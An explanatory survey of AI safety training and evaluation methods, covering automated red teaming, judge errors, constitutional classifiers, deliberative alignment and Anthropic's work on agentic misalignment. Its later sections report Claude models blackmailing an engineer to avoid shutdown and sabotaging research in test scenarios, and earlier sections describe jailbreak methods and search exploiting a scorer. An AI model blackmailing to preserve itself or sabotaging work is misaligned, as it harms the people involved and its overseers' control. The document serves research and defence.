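To check the evaluators, four of the researchers labelled 100 responses. Any two of them agreed on 83% of responses on average. GPT-4 agreed with them on 81% and Llama Guard on 78%, and Rainbow Teaming concludes that both are good proxies for people. But the human labellers called about 70% of the responses unsafe, so much of this agreement could occur by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.60 between people, 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama Guard. By this measure, GPT-4 looks almost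 as good as another person, and Llama Guard noticeably worse. Rainbow Teaming reports no comparison with people for the Llama 2 judge that selected the prompts.

Training on the collected prompts made the target much harder to attack. Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times against Llama 2-chat 7B, producing 1,500 prompts. They had a larger model write refusals to 1,200 of them, fine-tuned the target on these prompts and refusals, and tested it on the remaining 300 prompts. The attack success rate fell from 92% to 0.3%, as judged by GPT-4. Because the test prompts came from the same process as the training prompts, repeating the whole search on the fine-tuned model is a better test. The repeated search reached a success rate of 39%, down from 92%. Scores on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge fell by less than a percentage point, and a reward model's rating of the target's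 helpfulness dropped slightly. None of these tests focused on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model trained only on refusals might start refusing.

### How selection collects the judge's mistakes

A judge that is usually right can still produce an archive that is mostly errors. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate prompts draw a harmful response, and that the judge correctly classifies 90% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones. It will correctly flag 45 of those 50 prompts and wrongly flag 95 of the other 950. If the search keeps every prompt the judge flags, about two-thirds of the archive will be mistakes. That proportion rises as the target model gets safer, because fewer prompts draw a harmful response.

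Comparing responses in pairs doesn't avoid this. If the judge overrates the harmfulness of a harmless response, the prompt that produced it can win its cell and stay there until the same judge rates a challenger's response as more harmful. Prompts lose when the judge underrates their harmful responses. Reinforcement learning can exploit a preference model's errors in the same way, but it changes the parameters of the model being trained instead of a collection of prompts.

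The clearest evidence in the Rainbow Teaming paper about the judge's accuracy comes from a smaller cybersecurity experiment, which searched for prompts that elicit insecure code or help with cyberattacks. The automated judge classified every prompt in the final archives as successful for all four target models. But human experts put the success rate at 94% and 92% for the two smaller models and 80% for the two larger ones.

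Samvelyan and colleagues also tried replacing the comparison judge with Llama Guard's score. The resulting archive scored higher with Llama Guard but lower with GPT-4, and the researchers thought its prompts were of lower quality. The search had exploited the scorer's weaknesses. It also nearly stopped improving, since no candidate can beat a score that is already at its maximum. This is a good argument for comparisons over scores, but it only shows that comparisons are harder to exploit. Without GPT-4 as a separate evaluator of both versions, the score-based one would have looked better.

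Some of the errors come from luck. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, describe this problem in robotics, where a robot can walk well once and then fall over using the same controller. MAP-Elites keeps whatever did well in its single trial, so the final archive can consist mostly of lucky, mediocre solutions. Language models' responses also vary from one attempt to the next. If the target refuses a prompt 19 times out of 20 but happens to comply when the program tests it, that prompt can hold its cell for the rest of the run.

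Lucky scores are fairly easy to correct. The simplest remedy is to test every solution several times and use the average, which works but takes a lot of computation. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) proposes keeping several solutions in each cell instead, with rules that avoid favouring lucky ones. Flageat and Cully explain that any solution in a cell can be replaced, even the best, so the search struggles to settle on the best ones.

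Retesting doesn't help if the judge makes the same mistake every time, and adding more judges may not help either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with 6,642 human labels on responses to several kinds of attack. On a balanced set of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did only slightly better than chance. For some requests, they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong answer. One attack, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and keeps the response that a judge considers most harmful. In one comparison it looked like the most effective attack, but after correction for the judge's false alarms it was the least effective.

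The judges would probably do better in ordinary use than these results suggest, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which removes most of the easy refusals. But a Rainbow Teaming archive is selected in much the same way, so this is the relevant test for it. All four judges were specialised models from 2024 or earlier, and a current frontier model may do considerably better.

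The same study recommends collecting several flagged responses per request before counting an attack as successful, and multiplying the success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirm. Both need some human labels. In *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), experts routinely audit a sample of the findings for false positives, and the system retests each weakness to see whether it can be triggered again. A human audit seems hard to avoid, because none of the other remedies can detect an error shared by all the judges.

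The errors affect training as well as measurement. If the judge labels a harmless answer as harmful, the developer will fine-tune the target to refuse a prompt it had handled acceptably. Enough of these examples could bring back the evasiveness that Bai and colleagues tried to remove.

### Later versions

Rainbow Teaming was soon used outside the original project. In his doctoral thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) says it helped to evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) cites it among the work behind the company's automated red teaming, which supplies evaluation and training sets. Google has extended this testing from policy violations to tone, helpfulness and neutrality. Researchers still use Rainbow Teaming as a baseline for new methods, as in *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026).

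*RainbowPlus* (Dang, Ngo and Hy, 2025) changed the selection rule so that each cell can hold any number of prompts, and a prompt qualifies if a judge gives the response a high enough probability of being unsafe. Against Ministral 8B, a small open model, it collected about 10,400 prompts where the original method collected 100. On one set of starting prompts, a variant restricted to the best prompt per cell raised the success rate from 54% to 96%. Success rates on commercial models were much lower, at 29% on GPT-4o Mini and 6% on GPT-4.1 Nano.

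However, RainbowPlus returns to the kind of scoring that the earlier search exploited. Its judge and evaluator are the one-billion- and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3, respectively, so they may well make some of the same mistakes. Its cells also accumulate prompts without replacing any, so a false alarm is never removed. Some of the improvement is surely real, but it's hard to say how much without human labels.

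In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) address the unchecked categories. They train several models to write attacks, and judges assess the category and style of each attack after the target has responded. The reward multiplies three probabilities: that the response is unsafe, that it belongs to the requested risk category, and that the prompt has the requested style. An attack that succeeds in the wrong category therefore gets a low reward. For example, if a response is 90% likely to be unsafe but only 20% likely to be in the requested category, and the prompt is 80% likely to have the requested style, the reward is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144.

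This is also closer to annotation with a constitution, because each of the 14 risk categories has a written definition. The researchers report a 27.63% improvement in grid coverage over earlier methods. But Llama Guard 3 scores harm in both training and the final evaluation, so these results are open to the same doubt as RainbowPlus's.

### Harms outside the grid

A full archive can still omit whole categories of risk. The ten risk categories of 2024 don't include defamation, privacy, intellectual property or false information about elections, which are all among the 14 categories in the 2025 work. A developer could have filled all 100 cells and fixed every weakness they revealed without learning whether the model leaks private information. Samvelyan and colleagues acknowledge that fixed categories are a limitation and suggest that future versions might discover categories automatically.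 Dang and colleagues say much the same about their own method.

This also applies to red-teaming without grids. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and simulated 22,500 attacks with varied instructions. Changing the area of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. They conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

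A known list of categories can also change what developers defend against. In *Organization Matters* (2025), a qualitative study of red teams, practitioners described defence teams that saw the list of risks in advance and strengthened the system against those patterns. Red teamers then found less in the listed categories and felt pressure to come up with something new instead of testing known weaknesses thoroughly.

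Some recent methods don't use a predefined grid. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) groups prompts into "species" by the compatibility of their text. *TreeTeaming* (2026) automatically explores strategies for attacking models that process images as well as text. Both should find a wider range of attacks, though a new wording or strategy can still lead to a familiar kind of harm. Both also still need a judge to recognise successful attacks. If the judge overlooks a kind of harm, even a wide search will discard the prompts that elicit it. A written definition of that harm might help, if the judge applies it.

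## Writing samples to fit a label in advance

In Constitutional AI and Rainbow Teaming, a judge makes its decision after reading text written by another model. A developer can also choose the label first, by taking a category from the constitution and instructing a language model to write a sample that belongs in it. Rainbow Teaming assigned its risk categories this way, but a judge still chose which prompts to keep.

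Developers mainly use this order to train classifiers that screen an assistant's inputs and outputs and block anything in a forbidden category. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, developed the method at Anthropic to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a domain.

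### From a constitution to a classifier

The constitution has a harmful list and a harmless list. In the version for chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing, formulating and weaponizing the most tightly controlled chemicals. The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as how soap works, and unrelated topics, such as making a sandwich. It also includes phishing scams, fake IDs and other harms unrelated to chemistry, so "harmless" in this dataset only means outside the scope of this constitution. Other safeguards have to deal with those harms.

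A helpful-only model, like the one that Constitutional AI started from, writes queries for the categories on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Even a helpful-only model sometimes refuses, and a refusal labelled as a harmful answer would teach the classifier to block refusals, so another model looks for accidental refusals and removes them. Sharma and colleagues also recommend removing off-topic answers.

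The next step, augmentation, creates more samples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt or rewriting them in the form of known jailbreaks. Each new version keeps the original's label, on the assumption that its meaning hasn't changed.

The researchers then fine-tune two classifiers on this data and on harmless material from outside contractors. One checks the user's input. The other checks the assistant's answer as it is generated, estimates after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds partly using real conversations, because harmful requests are far rarer in ordinary use than in the training data.

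The classifiers worked best when the researchers started from a model with only pretraining. Starting from one that Anthropic had already trained to be harmless gave worse results, probably because that training made it harder for the model to learn the constitution's definition of harm. For example, such a model might classify any discussion of explosives as harmful when the constitution covers only chemical weapons.

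### Robustness, refusals and cost

The best-known results come from two systems. The first was a prototype that Sharma and colleagues opened to 405 invited red teamers, about 183 of whom were active. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get it to answer ten questions, with rewards of up to $15,000. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product.

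The researchers then trained a more practical version with a longer harmless list. In automated tests, it blocked 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the assistant's own safety training. It raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or only about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested, and increased the computation required by 23.7%. The classifiers made far more mistakes on difficult chemistry, wrongly flagging 26% of the questions in one graduate-level benchmark, though larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* adds that a bug bounty programme eventually found one universal jailbreak.

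In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the 2025 design and compared it with three newer ones. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, rebuilt | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
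| One classifier reads question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Same, with a cheaper classifier screening first | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final version, with a probe screening first | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The probe in the final version is a very small classifier that reads the assistant's internal activations, which the assistant computes anyway. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running the assistant. Red teamers found no universal jailbreak in an estimated 1,736 hours.

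Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87% lower than in the original system, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. The rebuilt 2025 design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, and the fairer comparison with that figure gives a drop of about a third. The vulnerability counts are also small enough for chance to matter. The saving in computation is beyond doubt, but it came from the architecture, since all four systems learned from the same kind of generated data.

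Labels that cover a whole conversation made the probe harder to train. Suppose two samples share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful. Ordinary training pushes the prediction for the opening toward 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted each token in proportion to e^z, where z is the probe's current harm score around that token. A token with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty.

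They also replaced the original hard labels with soft ones from a trained classifier, and the probe did about equally well with either. Soft labels had worked much better in Constitutional AI, where the two responses being compared were often close. A sample written to fit a category may be a clearer case, although the classifier that supplied the soft labels had learned from generated data.

### Pairing harmful samples with harmless ones

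A classifier can catch most requests about arson by flagging the word "accelerant", but it will then block fire investigators too. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI and the Karunya Institute of Technology and Sciences, describes a dataset built to prevent this and an openly available classifier trained on it, which checks users' prompts before they reach an assistant.

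Its constitution has 46 files divided into 2,940 subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses a classifier is most likely to confuse with harm. In a single call, the generating model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin that keeps the topic, tone and as much of the vocabulary as possible but changes the purpose. The twin takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or forensic work.

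Of the 1,259,451 records in the finished dataset, 35.0% are harmful and 47.9% are harmless cases near a boundary. The remaining 17.2% are more general harmless prompts, meant to stop the classifier from flagging prompts just because they are unfamiliar. A prompt, its twin and all their translations stay together in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise the classifier could be trained on one prompt in a pair and recognize its topic when tested on the other.

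The smaller of the two HaloGuard models, with 0.8 billion parameters, averaged an F1 score of 90.9 across seven benchmarks, while the best competing open model scored 87.0. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught. Some of this lead may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, because the developers took examples of phrasing from the training portions of several of them.

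The developers also reviewed 1,420 of their models' apparent errors and concluded that the benchmark label was wrong in 51.5% of them. One benchmark, for instance, labelled a request for a joke about men as harmful. Correcting these labels cut the smaller model's rate of missed harm from 9.5% to 3.1%. However, the developers judged the cases by their own constitution, and the correction could only improve the score because they reviewed only disagreements between the model and the benchmark. They would have missed any mistake that the two shared.

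### A principle and three samples

HaloGuard's constitution prohibits help with choosing or using flammable substances to make a fire spread faster or harder to put out. Suppose a model writes these three prompts for that principle:

| Label in the instruction | Generated prompt | Label that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Which accelerant would burn down my landlord's garage before the fire crew arrives? | Harmful |
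| Harmless | How can a pour pattern show investigators that someone used an accelerant? | Harmless |
| Harmful | The detective in my novel finds traces of an accelerant in a burnt garage. What would she conclude? | Harmless |

The first two prompts are both about accelerants, so a classifier can't tell them apart by that word and has to use something closer to the purpose of the request. The third was supposed to be harmful, but the generating model wrote something milder. It is still labelled harmful because the label comes from the instruction, so unless someone catches the mistake, the classifier will learn to block a harmless question about a detective story.

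The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a model is told to write a harmless lesson on fire investigation but includes usable directions for setting a fire, the classifier learns to allow such directions when they are presented as educational.

### Rare categories and close cases

Writing samples to fit a label is most useful for harms that seldom appear in real data. As with the Rainbow Teaming archive, when harmful samples are rare, even a fairly accurate judge flags mostly false alarms. If one conversation in 10,000 asks for help with arson, and a judge catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the others, less than 1% of the conversations it flags are arson requests. If the developer instead asks a model to write 1,000 arson requests and 5% turn out not to be arson requests, 950 of the labels are right, however rare arson is in real conversations.

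The constitution can also direct the generating model to write near-identical requests with opposite purposes. These close cases are hard to collect because few real users write them. Sharma and colleagues tested whether generated harmless samples help by removing them and keeping only the fixed pool of harmless material. They report that including the generated samples improved robustness by over 40%, because a classifier that makes fewer false alarms can use a stricter threshold.

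However, a category still has to appear in the constitution before anyone can generate samples for it. The samples also depend on how the generating model interprets the wording. For example, Anthropic's harmless list includes "very basic or vague information" about chemical weapons, and the model's interpretation determines what counts as basic.

### Wrong labels and artificial style

Developers usually still use a judge to filter out generated samples that don't match their label. HaloGuard's developers check that each prompt matches its label, remove refusals, and have a judge rewrite prompts that have drifted from the constitution. They added a better refusal detector after a translation model replied with a refusal in Swahili, which entered the dataset as a harmless prompt.

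A checking model can be wrong. In a small Amharic trial, one rejected 29 of 30 translations of harmful prompts as unfaithful, although manual review found them accurate. The developers turned that check off for Amharic and several other African languages. Sharma and colleagues dropped one source of data for their improved classifiers because supposedly harmless queries from automated red teaming were too close to the harmful categories and made the labels noisy.

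Correct labels don't prevent a classifier from learning a shortcut. Generated prompts tend to be longer, tidier and more explicit than real ones. If most harmful samples are generated and most harmless ones come from people, a classifier can do well by recognizing machine-written prose. A test set from the same sources won't reveal this, since the shortcut works there too. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, the generated harmless samples may have helped partly by making style a less reliable clue, as well as by marking the boundary between harmful and harmless. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

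HaloGuard imitates the length and tone of real prompts in its samples, and applies the same disguises and formatting to harmful and harmless ones. An early version had translated only the harmful prompts, and its classifier rated the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as almost certainly unsafe. Translating the harmless prompts too reduced the problem, but the smaller model still flags 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 16.2% in a mostly European group. HaloGuard attributes the higher rate to thin coverage of Indic languages, which has little to do with the wording of the constitution.

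### Reading the policy at run time

All of these classifiers learn from samples and are not given the constitution when they classify content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two openly available models that instead receive a written policy together with the content, reason about how the policy applies, and then return a label. A gaming forum could write its own policy on discussing cheats, then revise it and apply the new version immediately, with no new samples or training. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies in this format.

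This flexibility is useful when a harm is new, the rules change often or a developer has few examples. But the reasoning takes more time and computation each time the model runs. In *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), reasoning added 170.7% to the average response time of models that classify unsafe content, or 34.9% when limited to one sentence. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computation in some of its recent launches. To reduce this, it often uses small classifiers to select the content its reasoning model reviews.

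Reading the policy doesn't necessarily make a model's labels more accurate. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* gives F1 scores for the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard of 82.9 on OpenAI's 2022 moderation benchmark and 79.3 on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts. The smallest HaloGuard model scored 83.7 and 83.5. The comparison is uneven because HaloGuard's developers borrowed phrasing from ToxicChat's training data and OpenAI used its own policies, but it shows that a tiny specialized classifier can compete with a much larger model.

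Sharma and colleagues also found that their trained classifiers beat a larger model they had only prompted to classify. But the prompt contained about a page of general criteria, not the constitution's lists, so this was a weak test of how well a model can classify by reading a policy at run time.

A model given the policy may still base its decisions partly on something else. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) cites an independent comparison that included Jev, a commercial model that chooses between written descriptions. When the testers swapped the words "yes" and "no" between the descriptions, about half of Jev's answers changed.

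## Filtering, rewriting and rewarding samples with a constitution

A classifier guards an assistant without changing it. To change how the assistant behaves, developers now give a judge model a constitution and use it to discard training samples that violate the constitution, rewrite samples to comply with it, or score the assistant's responses during reinforcement learning. The 2022 method already rewrote responses and used a preference model to score them, but it applied only one short principle at a time. A current judge may use a whole section of a constitution, or all of it, and reason at length before giving its answer.

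The jobs pass on very different amounts of information:

| Job | What the judge produces | What the assistant learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Keep or discard, at most one bit per sample | The surviving samples, in their original wording |
| Rewriting | A whole new text | Every token of the new text |
| Rewarding | A number for each response, or a choice between two | Its own responses, which training makes more or less likely |

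Suppose a judge reads 12,500 samples and discards 20% of them. A yes-or-no decision carries a full bit of information only when both answers are equally likely. With an 80/20 split, each decision carries about 0.72 bits, so all 12,500 carry about 9,000 bits. The 10,000 remaining samples may contain millions of tokens, but the judge wrote none of them. If the judge instead rewrote answers of 500 tokens each, and each token carried one bit, 18 answers would carry about as much information as all the filtering decisions.

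Much of the extra information in a rewritten answer is unrelated to the constitution, though, and includes phrases the judge overuses and mistakes it makes. A recurring flaw in the judge's rewriting can end up in every sample, whereas each bad sample that a filter wrongly passes adds only one to the data.

A whole-number score from 0 to 10 carries at most 3.5 bits of information and doesn't indicate what a better response would contain. But the judge can score responses as the assistant produces them during training, which the 2022 judge never did, and can continue until training ends.

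### One judge for filtering and reward

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes an early method in which the same judge, given written rules called safety specifications, filters samples and then supplies rewards. OpenAI developed the method for its o-series models, which write a chain of thought before they answer.

The process starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful but not trained in safety. A script gives the model prompts sorted by safety category, with that category's specification in the system prompt. The model reasons about the specification and answers, and OpenAI uses the judge's scores to decide which samples to keep. The script then deletes the specification from the kept samples before fine-tuning, so the model has to learn to recall and apply rules that are no longer in its prompt. Researchers call this technique context distillation. In the final stage,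 reinforcement learning, the judge still has the specification when it scores the model's new answers.

During that stage the judge receives the prompt and the final answer but not the chain of thought, according to BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. If the reward depended on the reasoning, the model could learn to write reasoning that the judge scores highly, even if it had nothing to do with the answer. So the reasoning comes mainly from the fine-tuning samples, and the reward only adjusts how well it works.

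OpenAI contrasts this with Constitutional AI, where, it says, only the labels enter training and the model never learns the text behind them. That's a little unfair to the 2022 critique phase, whose rewritten answers did pass on some effect of the principles, though not their wording. In one of OpenAI's published samples, a user asks in a simple letter-substitution code how to take payments for a porn site without the police tracing them. The model decodes the message in its chain of thought, works through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refuses.

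OpenAI reported that o1, the first model in the series, resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro while refusing fewer harmless requests. All of these models are now out of date. The comparison also doesn't show how much the judge contributed. OpenAI attributes some safety failures to models having to answer instantly, so reasoning in general could explain part of o1's advantage.

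### What followed deliberative alignment

Other researchers soon used the same method on open models. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) lists several projects that collected safety reasoning, filtered it and used it to train small models derived from DeepSeek's. One project added mathematics problems to the refusals so that the model would not refuse everything. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) compared several models that write the reasoning and found that larger ones wrote fewer harmful responses, which leaves less for a filter to remove.

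*SpecAlign* (2026) turns a specification into pairs of better and worse responses, and repeats the whole process for ten different specifications. It trains three open models of 8 to 20 billion parameters partly by imitation and partly on the pairs, in a ratio of one to three. GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, then scores how well the trained models comply with the rules. This is useful evidence that the method isn't limited to one company's document, but someone would have to check the compliance scores, because they are themselves labels from a weak judge.

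In DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), the judge writes its own principles for each query, then critiques and scores the responses according to them. It does this several times in parallel, with different principles each time, and a vote determines the final reward. More samples make the judge more accurate and its scores more finely graded. But a developer who uses this method can't read in advance what the reward will favour, and so gives up the main public advantage of a constitution.

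OpenAI has since measured how well its models comply with its whole Model Spec, and reports rates of 72% for GPT-4o, 80% for o3, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. The models differ in many ways, so the figures don't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. OpenAI calls such techniques helpful but not a complete solution, partly because a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons.

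### Filtering out bad behaviour at Anthropic

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the best published comparison of filtering and rewriting in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to correct Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In the best-known dilemma, the model is an agent with access to a company's emails, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. The model sometimes blackmailed the engineer.

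The researchers call such tests honeypots, because each offers an unethical way to achieve a goal. They used three, covering blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime. The misalignment rate is how often the model chooses the unethical option, averaged over the three tests. For Claude Sonnet 4 it was 22%.

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the fault came mainly from a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, whereas in the honeypots the model acted on its own with software tools. In these unfamiliar situations, it seems to have relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in stories behave. In the sabotage test, it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

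The researchers tried to reduce misalignment by training on good behaviour in similar scenarios. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of these scenarios and used a judge to keep only transcripts in which the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. Training on about 10,000 of these transcripts, or 30 million tokens, reduced the misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts by the score of Anthropic's preference model was even less effective. The researchers think that this model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such settings.

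They then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses and removed them before training, as in deliberative alignment. The most effective version told the model to acknowledge uncertainty about the right course of action, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to humans. The same kind of filter removed transcripts in which the assistant did what the scenario tempted it to do. Training on the rest lowered the rate to about 3%. The team repeated some of these measurements with 8,000 transcripts in every dataset and got similar results, so the number of samples doesn't explain the difference. With a larger dataset of about 85 million tokens, the rate fell to about 1%.

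Kutasov and colleagues still didn't consider training on near-copies of the tests a good solution. It lowered the score on the tests but did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit, so the developer loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Among Anthropic's released models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 had any training on these scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5.

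### Six steps to difficult advice

The researchers got better results with conversations that look nothing like the tests. In these, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant has to respond thoughtfully and in line with the constitution. The team built the dataset in six steps:

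1. Divide the constitution into smaller sections that different prompts can cover.
2. Generate scenarios in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of fairly high stakes, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Have Claude draft the user's prompt.
4. Have Claude review the prompt and improve it, for example by removing the long, tidy explanations that real users rarely write.
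5. Generate a response with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Show Claude the whole transcript and the relevant section of the constitution, and have it rewrite the response to fit the section as closely as possible.

In a randomly chosen example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether to let automated defences act on a larger share of the network without human approval. Attackers have been exploiting the delay while humans approve a response, but an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. Claude declines to name a threshold, because the decision depends on details of the grid and belongs with the people responsible for it. It suggests ways to speed up approval without giving the automation more authority, and asks whether anyone has dealt with the causes of the earlier blackout.

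Training on 3 million tokens of this data reduced misalignment on the honeypots to about 1%, as did training on 85 million tokens of imitation honeypots. The model trained on the smaller dataset also did best on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

The researchers then left out individual steps. Without step 4, the misalignment rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. Without step 6, the final rewrite, it was 19%, barely below the original model's 22%.

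This is surprising because step 5 already tells the model to follow the constitution. With imitation honeypots, adding instructions was enough to reach 3%, but here instructions alone achieved almost nothing. Perhaps any sensible response to an imitation honeypot shows the model something it can use in the real one. Advice to a grid operator has little in common with blackmail, so only the explanation can carry over, and it has to be good. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 for these experiments and expect newer models could merge the drafting and rewriting steps. The separate rewrite may therefore have helped as much because the first drafts were weak as because rewriting is useful in general.

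### Why a correct label can carry so little

All 10,000 transcripts in the filtering experiment had a correct label, since the assistant really had not taken the bait. To see why they taught so little, suppose that a model π passes the judge's check on some prompt with probability P, and that the developer fine-tunes it on its own passing responses. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which training pushes the model's parameters. At the start of training, its average over passing responses y is

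E[∇ ln π(y) | y passes] = ∇P / P = ∇ ln P

On average, training on the filtered samples only pushes the model toward passing more often. If the model already passes every time on a prompt, its pass rate can't rise, so the average push is zero however many correct transcripts the developer collects. Even where the model sometimes fails, the filter doesn't favour a well-reasoned refusal over a lucky one, because both pass.

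A judge that checks only for sabotage would give the same label to two transcripts published by Kutasov and colleagues, because in both the assistant could undermine a rival AI system and doesn't. The assistant's reasoning differs between them. Without added instructions, it mostly analyses the situation, noting how often the rival misses safety faults in ships, and rules out sabotage in a sentence or two. With added instructions, it considers its obligations at some length, reasoning that altering the performance data would be falsification, that the metric really is unfair, and that it should object through proper channels.

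An assistant that doesn't commit sabotage might think sabotage is wrong, expect to be caught, or have failed to notice the opportunity. These reasons lead to the same action in the training scenarios but to different actions elsewhere. Askell and colleagues give a milder example in the constitution. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when this isn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it cares more about covering itself than about meeting their needs.

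The context of a response also changes what a model learns from it. Kutasov and colleagues placed an instruction to stop at nothing before well-behaved responses during training. Because that instruction normally makes the model behave worse, training it to behave well anyway reduced misalignment further, even though the responses and their labels were the same with or without the instruction.

In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues find a similar weakness in models used as judges, which can reach correct verdicts for incorrect reasons because developers train and test them on the verdict alone. They argue that this makes the judges less reliable when reinforcement learning produces new kinds of responses. They propose measuring how well a judge's reasoning matches human reasoning, as well as how often its verdicts match human verdicts.

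### How far the comparison holds

The 15% and 1% figures are not a fair comparison of filtering and rewriting, because the two judges had different tasks. The filter checked only whether the assistant had done what it was being baited into doing, while the rewriting judge was given a section of the constitution and worked on the whole response. A filter that kept only the responses most in line with the constitution might have done much better than 15%, although it could still choose only among responses the model was able to write.

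Rewriting a response to follow the constitution may also make it clearer, more thorough and better argued, and any of these changes could reduce misalignment. There is no control dataset in which Claude improves the same responses without seeing the constitution. If training on such a dataset also reduced misalignment to about 1%, the benefit would come mostly from better writing or more careful thought rather than from the constitution. Rewriting the responses with a different constitution would also be a useful test.

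All of the experiments come from one developer, which chose the tests and trained its own models, mostly small and medium ones. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They warn that other companies may get different results, that their tests cover a finite set of scenarios, and that they can't fully explain why some of their methods work. The gap between 19% and 1% is large enough that the final rewrite probably had some effect, but it is much less clear exactly what it added.

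There is no comparable test of rewarding samples. Most of the experiments used fine-tuning because it is quicker to repeat. The researchers say only that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, and they list making rewards consistent with the constitution as an unsolved problem.

### Rewriting whole documents

Anthropic also uses the constitution to write documents that resemble pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Claude lists about a hundred kinds of document, divides them into several thousand narrower kinds, then writes drafts of each. A new instance of Claude reviews every draft against the constitution and rewrites it, though its instructions allow it to leave a good draft unchanged, unlike some of the 2022 critique requests. A final score for consistency with the constitution determines which documents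 are kept.

Training on many of these documents, with an emphasis on stories about admirable AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories didn't have to be about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers wrote some of them to show good mental health, such as setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism, but they aren't sure whether this mattered or whether any story about a kind and ethical AI would have the same effect.

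Models learned the contents of the constitution better from documents than from the same material written as questions and answers. Models that recalled the text well also tended to do well on the blackmail test, so they hadn't merely memorised it. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think, and this gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5.

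The improvement survived later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. When the researchers varied that training by adding descriptions of software tools and more complex system prompts to ordinary chat exercises, the model improved faster on the honeypots, even though it never needed the tools.

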